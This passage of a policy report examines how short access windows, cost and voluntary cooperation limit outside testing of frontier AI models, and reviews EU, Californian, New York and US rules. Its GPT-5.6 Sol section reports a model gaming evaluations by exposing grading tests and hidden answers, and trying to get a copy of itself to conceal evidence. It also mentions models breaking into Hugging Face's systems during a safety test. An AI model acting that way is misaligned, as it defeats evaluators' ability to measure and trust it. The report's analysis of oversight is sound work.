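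Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period. If evaluators can see the probability a model assigns to each answer on a multiple-choice test, they need only a single run. Estimating that probability from 100 sampled answers would leave a standard error of up to five percentage points. Reading the probability directly works best when the model answers without reasoning first, because each chain of reasoning can lead to a different answer.

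### The steps of a METR evaluation

METR's minimum of one to two weeks includes setting up access to the model before the practice tasks and main runs described earlier. For an unreleased model, METR has to arrange security controls and deal with unfamiliar faults in the API. For an open-weight model, it has to find a host that runs the model correctly and keeps no data, because many of METR's tasks are private.

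After the runs, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens and uses language models, keyword searches and manual reading to look for cheating. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide how to score them before METR calculates the time horizon.

The longest delays were for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and the process does not explain them. METR was preparing a larger set of tasks at the time, and had probably put off measuring the two models, or publishing the results, until the new tasks were ready. Both results came out within a week of the new set.

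### Staff, usage limits and money

In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some evaluators said they now had days with a new model, down from weeks. Researchers often share one connection to an unreleased model with other testers, and the developer limits how much they can use it.

Suppose a test requires 1,000 runs averaging five million tokens each, or five billion in total, and the developer limits use to two million tokens a minute. One tester could finish in about 42 hours. If four testers each ran the same test and shared the limit equally, each would need almost seven days, which is as long as METR's whole access to GPT-4.5.

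Computing is also expensive. The Princeton-led researchers paid about $27 per task to run Opus 4 on SWE-bench Verified. At that price, 1,000 runs would cost about $27,000, and METR's longer tasks would probably cost more.

Harder tests can cost far more to create. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 flaws would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model. One AI company dismissed the problem, suggesting that its model could search for new flaws on the open internet.

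### Access that a developer can withhold

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the short testing windows, usage limits and expensive benchmarks all arise because companies choose whether to give outsiders early access, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side".

A developer can also stop cooperating with a tester. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the AI Security Institute did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release to selected US organisations in 2026. A year earlier, Anthropic had described giving government researchers models at several stages of development, and had changed its safeguards in response to their findings. The institute could still find problems in Mythos 5.1 later, but too late for Anthropic to fix them before the launch.

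Voluntary access matters most for closed models and for tests that need the model's unedited reasoning or a version without safety filters, neither of which customers get. But METR's coverage of open-weight models has gaps, so voluntary access does not explain every delay.

Some evaluators think testing just before release is too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argued that a capable and misaligned model could do harm during its training or internal tests. Shortly before Axios published its article, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. For harm of that kind, the important delay is the time between a model gaining an ability and someone noticing, which counting from public release does not measure.

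### GPT-5.6 Sol: a result on time but unreliable

METR had early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and published its report on 26 June 2026. It could not say how capable the model was, because its time-horizon estimate depended on how METR treated the model's cheating. By then, this was a bigger difficulty than getting a result in time.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
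|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

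A simplified example shows how the same runs can give such different horizons. Suppose a model attempts many tasks that take people 16 hours. It solves 40% honestly, passes 30% by cheating and fails the other 30%. Its success rate q is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the evaluator leaves out the cheating runs, it is 40 out of 70, or 57%. The time-horizon curve then gives:

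h = t × (q / (1 − q))^(1/β)

Here t is 16 hours. If β, the steepness of the curve, is 0.6, close to the value for Opus 4.5, the horizon is about 8, 66 or 26 hours.

None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure, METR's standard method, may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out the runs left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

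None of these figures was robust, so METR had to rely partly on OpenAI's own benchmark scores to judge the model, even though an outside test was supposed to check the developer's evidence.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice and report incidents. But in one of these incidents, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR warned that if less misbehaviour were visible in a later model, this could simply mean that the model had learned to hide it. Evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems to check, which they do not normally get when testing a model before release.

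### Academic papers test older models

Most academic research on AI models is much slower than METR or the benchmark owners. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far the models evaluated in academic studies were from the frontier. A database search of publications from January 2022 to April 2026 found 112,303 records that mentioned language models. Of these, 18,574 evaluated models in medicine, law, programming, education or scientific reasoning, and 12,668 had enough information to score.

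For each paper, they compared two scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

gap = C_frontier − C_tested

The best public model at the time of a test scored a median of 10.45 points higher than the model the paper tested. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points. By Epoch AI's rule that five points correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the best public model could handle tasks about four times as long as the typical paper's model could. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

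The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the test dates, because only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave one. If their estimates were too late, they compared some models with rivals that did not yet exist when the tests took place. For the 746 papers that stated a date and had a scored model, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or a factor of about 1.6 in time horizon. But those papers may come from more careful researchers, who choose newer models.

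Slow publication is only part of the problem. Some researchers tested a cheaper model, such as GPT-4o mini, when a stronger one from the same family was available. Others did not report important settings. Only 21.2% of the full texts of papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not realise that the study used a small model with reasoning switched off.

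Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the studies, so they do not know how many conclusions would change with a better model. A paper can be right about an older model but still be poor evidence of what the developer's newest one can do.

### Outside tests in developers' own reports

Developers could shorten the wait by publishing outside test results when they release a model, but few open-weight developers seem to do so. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. Copied scores were another common weakness, with developers in 22 reports taking at least some of their rivals' results from other publications. Developers reran all the models under the same conditions in only eight reports.

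Türkoğlu drew the 40 reports at random from 64 eligible ones linked in the documentation of a widely used software library. They date from 2020 onwards, and only 12 are from 2025 or 2026, so they are better evidence of long-standing habits than of practice in 2025. The sample also leaves out models with no linked report, which are probably the least documented.

Two AI models read each report and a third settled their disagreements. A program checked that every quotation was real, but no person has checked the coding. The first two models agreed well on whether a report included third-party tests, so the count of eight is probably close to correct.

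In the other 32 reports, all the evidence a reader had on release day came from the developer. Outsiders can test a model later, as they did with DeepSeek-R1, so this figure doesn't show how many models they ever tested.

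## What the delays mean for governance

Outsiders have little time to test a model before its developer decides whether to release it. Customers, investors and governments often act within days of the launch, when most of the evidence still comes from the developer. Deciding this early can lead to two kinds of mistakes.

Delays in outside testing make two mistakes more likely. The first is acting on an inflated claim, for example by switching suppliers because of a coding score that nobody else can reproduce. Buyers have nothing to compare the score with until an outsider publishes a result on the same test. The second is missing a capability that nobody has measured, such as an ability to break into company networks. In this case the delay begins when the model gains the ability, perhaps months before release, and quick results on other tests don't shorten it. Giving outside testers only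 brief access before release makes this second mistake more likely.

OpenAI's 25% score for o3 on FrontierMath overstated the performance a customer would get, but a regulator would have learned more from it than from Epoch AI's 10% about what the model could do for a well-funded user.

### What the rules require

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Due by release | Outside tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|
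| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published July 2025 | Report to the EU's AI Office | Expected, with two exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Public report | Optional, but large developers must disclose their extent |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Public report | Same as California |
| US executive order | Voluntary, signed June 2026 | Nothing | Up to 30 days of government access |

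The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. The code of practice gives companies one way to meet those duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, dates the code to 10 July 2025.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code requires signatories to complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. They must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless they searched early and could not appoint any, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one.

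To count as similarly safe, a model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. The company can run these benchmarks itself. Unlike in a launch announcement, it benefits here from a low score, which a weak test set-up could produce. The code tries to prevent this by requiring state-of-the-art efforts to bring out a model's abilities.

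The company must give the AI Office a report by the day the model goes on the market. It can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report justifying the release and the office thinks the company is acting in good faith. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

After release, the code also requires companies to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The "similarly safe" exception applies here too. Except in rare cases, a company can delay an evaluator's findings for at most 30 business days (six weeks).

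The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers must publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These larger developers must state how far outside evaluators took part, but can comply by saying that none did.

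If this law had been in force in March 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had exceeded its computing threshold, Google could not easily have waited weeks to publish a model card. The law has no general exception for "experimental" releases. But it exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so Google might have argued that its early users were evaluating Gemini.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought the law close to California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' transparency reports as identical. The main remaining differences are in incident reporting and rulemaking. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report a critical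 safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York's financial regulator also gets broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

All these computing thresholds would have missed DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underneath R1, gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token:

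6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

The computing used to train V3 was a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American states' threshold. To reach the EU threshold, DeepSeek would have had to use twice as much computing to turn V3 into R1 as it used to train V3.

### The US order of June 2026

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. It concerns hacking and directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities and decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

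It also told officials to design a voluntary framework by 1 August, under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model before release. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes that the access period of up to 30 days comes before release to "other trusted partners", which may be earlier than the public release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that this period was shortened from 90 days, and quotes a clause that rules out mandatory licensing.

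CAISI tested Claude Opus 4.5 before its launch in November 2025. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) overlooks this test when it calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

The government has since gone beyond a voluntary arrangement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes how, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework.

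Classified tests could help officials find a dangerous hacking ability before criminals do, but they won't help customers check whether an advertised score is accurate.

### The 20-day standard and the access periods of 2025

The EU code says evaluators need adequate time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. The table compares that figure with the 2025 access periods described earlier, plus one that Charnock and colleagues report for Claude Sonnet 4. It counts weekdays from first access to the day before release and ignores public holidays.

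| Model | Outside tester | Access before release | Business days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | About a week | About 5 |
| o3 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | 11 or 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Outside evaluators | One week | 5 |
| GPT-5 | METR | 10 July to 7 August | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AI Security Institute | 22 to 29 September | 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 4 to 19 November | 11 |
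| Claude Opus 4.5 | AI Security Institute | 8 days of testing | 6–8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week | 5 |

Outside testers had a median of five business days of access, a quarter of the 20-day standard. Only GPT-5 meets the standard, and only if the days are counted generously. METR gave OpenAI its preliminary results on 1 August, 16 business days after first getting the model. If the Future of Life Institute is right that no outsider had more than two to three weeks of continuous access, the figure for GPT-5 is at most 10 to 15 business days.

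None of this shows that a company broke the code. Four of the models came out before the code existed, and METR's access to GPT-5 began on the day the code was published. Charnock and colleagues call the 20 days a requirement in one passage, but the code allows shorter periods where a risk or method needs less time. They also write that no company appears to have given outside evaluators more than 20 days, although outsiders had versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months.

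The American window is about the same length, since 30 calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for it in their release schedules. But the order allows for "up to" 30 days, so a company could offer the government one week and still take part.

### Does quick public retesting make new rules unnecessary?

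Outsiders corrected some of 2025's most prominent claims within days, without help from any law. These included o3's FrontierMath score, Llama 4's LMArena rating and the claim about GPT-5 and the Erdős problems. Developers' GPQA Diamond scores were already close to Epoch AI's. A law requiring official approval of every benchmark score would have added cost and delay and done little to make the claims more accurate.

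However, the quick corrections mostly involved famous models and tests that were cheap to run. Reuel and colleagues found that few scores are reported by more than one source. Corrections can also come too late for people who have already acted, as Nvidia's investors did after DeepSeek-R1's release.

Public retesting is much less effective at finding capabilities that developers missed. A developer that has not noticed a dangerous ability makes no claim about it for outsiders to correct, and customers cannot easily look for the ability themselves because safety filters block their attempts. The case for legally required access is therefore much stronger for dangerous abilities than for ordinary benchmark scores.

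### Consumer-protection law

California and New York both ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They also ban large developers from making such statements about compliance with their own safety frameworks. Both states excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A false claim that a model could not help anyone build a biological weapon could break these laws, but an exaggerated coding score would not.

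General consumer-protection law covers more. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against advertising likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, and it expects advertisers to have evidence for factual claims before they make them. In April 2025 it accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent testing had found 53% on general-purpose text. The FTC can therefore challenge the test scores a company advertises.

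Most of the 2025 gaps would be harder to prosecute. OpenAI had mentioned the "aggressive" settings behind o3's 25%, and Anthropic had explained how it produced Sonnet 4.5's higher score. Courts usually assume that no reasonable buyer relies on a vague boast such as xAI's "the most intelligent model in the world". Meta's LMArena rating for Llama 4 would make a stronger case because it came from a different version than the one it released, although Meta disclosed this in fine print.

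Legal action is also slow. An investigation can take many months, whereas OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 in some uses after 56 days. The threat of a case may make companies more careful about future claims, but it will rarely help someone choosing a model now.

### Longer access

A simple calculation shows why testing time matters for dangerous abilities. Suppose a model has a chance p of completing a harmful task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that an evaluator sees no success in n attempts is:

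(1 − p)^n

If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts, an evaluator with time for 50 attempts has a 36% chance of missing the ability. With 200 attempts, the chance falls to about 2%. An attacker would need 50 attempts on average to succeed. At $50 each, that would cost about $2,500, which can be worth paying even if a 2% success rate looks negligible in a report.

More time also lets evaluators improve the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites the AI Security Institute's tests on simulated computer networks, where raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so even that result was a lower bound on the model's ability.

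Longer testing takes more staff time and may delay a release. The model may also change before it comes out, but an evaluator can limit that problem by repeating the most important tests on the final version.

Evaluators' limited capacity is a bigger obstacle. An organisation that tested each of 2025's 22 main models for 20 business days (28 calendar days) before release would have had an average of 1.7 models under test at any time (22 × 28 / 365). Because the releases came in clusters, it would have been testing five on 4 November: Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Longer access would therefore require more evaluators or an agreement about who tests which model.

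### Graded levels of access

The EU code calls for adequate access without fixing exactly what that includes. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to make it more precise:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers, reasoning, and versions without safeguards | Outline of training data and the company's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| 2 | Level 1, plus output probabilities and the ability to train the model further | Detailed test methods and settings | At least 20 business days |
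| 3 | Full access to the model's internal workings | Full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

They suggest level 1 for minor updates and low-risk models, level 2 for large gains in ability, and level 3 when a release decision depends on the results. They interpret the EU code as requiring at least level 1. Eight of the nine access periods in 2025 were too short to meet that level.

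Deeper access creates security risks. Output probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and a version without safeguards could help a malicious evaluator carry out a cyberattack. Evaluators who work with several companies might also pass what they learn at one company to another, even by accident.

Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, records of who opened which files, and supervised on-site work. A company can let evaluators examine a model through a controlled connection without handing over its parameters. They consider level 2 achievable now because companies have already offered several parts of it. Level 3 is more speculative because outside evaluators have not tried it on closed models.

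Companies also have considerable discretion in applying the levels. Whether a gain in ability is large enough for level 2 is a matter of judgement, and before outside tests begin, that judgement rests mainly on the developer's own results.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group before releasing it to the public. The EU code lists this among its examples of safety measures, and the US order assumes a similar sequence, in which the government gets the model first, then trusted partners, then everyone else. If testers find a problem in the first stage, fewer people have been exposed to it.

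The drawbacks depend on who gets access first. Early customers gain an advantage over competitors, and a developer can leave out an evaluator it finds inconvenient. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations before the UK's AI Security Institute had tested it.

Staged release can also delay outside checks of the developer's claims, as it did with o3. A developer could avoid this by holding back its scores until general release, or by letting evaluators publish theirs alongside its own. But scores published early may not apply to the model the public eventually gets. ARC Prize tested o3 early, and OpenAI later released a different model.

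For open-weight models, the code suggests withholding the parameters at first. This gives testers some time, but the developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

### Testing during training

Tests just before release come too late to prevent harm during development. The EU code therefore asks companies to run lighter tests throughout development, at points they choose in advance based on time, training compute or other measures. It does not require outside evaluators to take part in these tests.

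California requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. If models' time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 68% between quarterly summaries.

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, favours testing models that are ready for release or already in use. Results from an unfinished model may reflect a temporary fault or an ability that later training changes. This is a good reason not to judge a finished product by early results, but a weaker reason to delay outside safety tests if the company's staff are already using the unfinished model.

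The forum also recommends that outsiders review the design of a developer's tests while the developer can still improve them. Such a review could reveal a badly chosen test without giving outsiders access to every version of the model.

### What developers want from evaluators

The Frontier Model Forum says outside tests can complement a company's own but should not replace them, because internal teams know their systems best. It says outsiders can check the developer's results, test the model with different methods, and supply expertise the company lacks. It also says developers should share no more information than necessary.

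The forum suggests concentrating checks on surprising scores and on those close to a danger threshold. It warns that repeating a test exactly requires nearly the same version of the model, as well as the original prompts and scoring rules, which outsiders often cannot get. Developers could partly solve this by publishing more about their tests.

OpenAI's guidance, dated 29 May 2026, mainly addresses tests that make a model look weaker than it is. OpenAI asks evaluators to state whether they are measuring a model's best performance, comparing models or testing safeguards, because each purpose needs a different set-up. OpenAI also asks them to report the software, tools and budget they used, and to explain how they checked for cheating, faulty tasks, contamination, refusals and deliberate underperformance.

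One of its examples is METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon, which fell from about 13 hours to about six after people reviewed the successful runs and excluded those that relied on cheating.

These standards are sensible, but developers often leave out even basic settings when they publish their own scores. If developers and outside testers followed the same standard, disagreements between their results would be much easier to explain.

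OpenAI also asks evaluators who measure its models' abilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own scaffold. This reduces the risk of underestimating a model, but evaluators who want to compare companies still need a separate test in a shared scaffold.

### Audits and independent funding

The California Assembly's analysis *SB 53* describes a mid-2025 draft of the bill that would have required annual outside audits of whether developers follow their own safety rules. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the young AI-auditing industry time to grow. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that California and New York both dropped their audit requirements from the final laws, although California's expert working group had recommended third-party audits.

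An annual audit would not have shortened the testing delay for any model in 2025, since some had successors within two months. It could still have caught a company that regularly skipped tests it had promised to run. The lack of auditors is a constraint, but a legal requirement with a fixed date would give new firms a reason to enter the business.

The EU code excludes evaluators who depend financially on the developer or are under its control when they reach their conclusions, but it does not specify how much paid work amounts to dependence. A firm that earns most of its income from one developer would presumably be excluded, while a large firm that receives a small fee might not be.

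Donations and public money avoid direct payment from developers, but donors can change their priorities, and government funding can affect trust in the results, as the political presentation of CAISI's DeepSeek report shows. Alternatively, all large developers could pay into a common fund, with an independent body choosing the evaluators. Companies might object to paying for tests of their competitors' models, and the body would need protection from lobbying.

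A developer could still refuse to let independently funded outsiders test an unreleased model. Funding reform would therefore work best alongside a legal right to test, at least for models that could pose serious risks.

Regulators also need staff, because even a report delivered on release day is of little use if nobody has time to read it. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the EU's computing threshold.

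### Marking scores as unverified

The easiest proposal to adopt is to label a score as unverified until an outsider has reproduced it. LMArena already marks some ratings as preliminary. Developers could do the same in launch announcements, and news organisations and buyers could ask them to without waiting for a new law.

Readers would soon ignore a plain "unverified" label, because it would apply to nearly every score on release day. A "verified" label could be worse, since an outsider can reproduce a score inflated by contamination or a faulty test.

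A more useful label would show who ran the test, which version of the model was tested, what tools and budget were used, and whether the questions were public. For Llama 4, it would have read "experimental chat version, not available to the public" next to the rating of 1417. For o3, it would have shown that the 25% on FrontierMath came from OpenAI's own run, which used an unusually large amount of computing power. Readers would have had those facts on the day of the announcement, before any outsider could test the released models.
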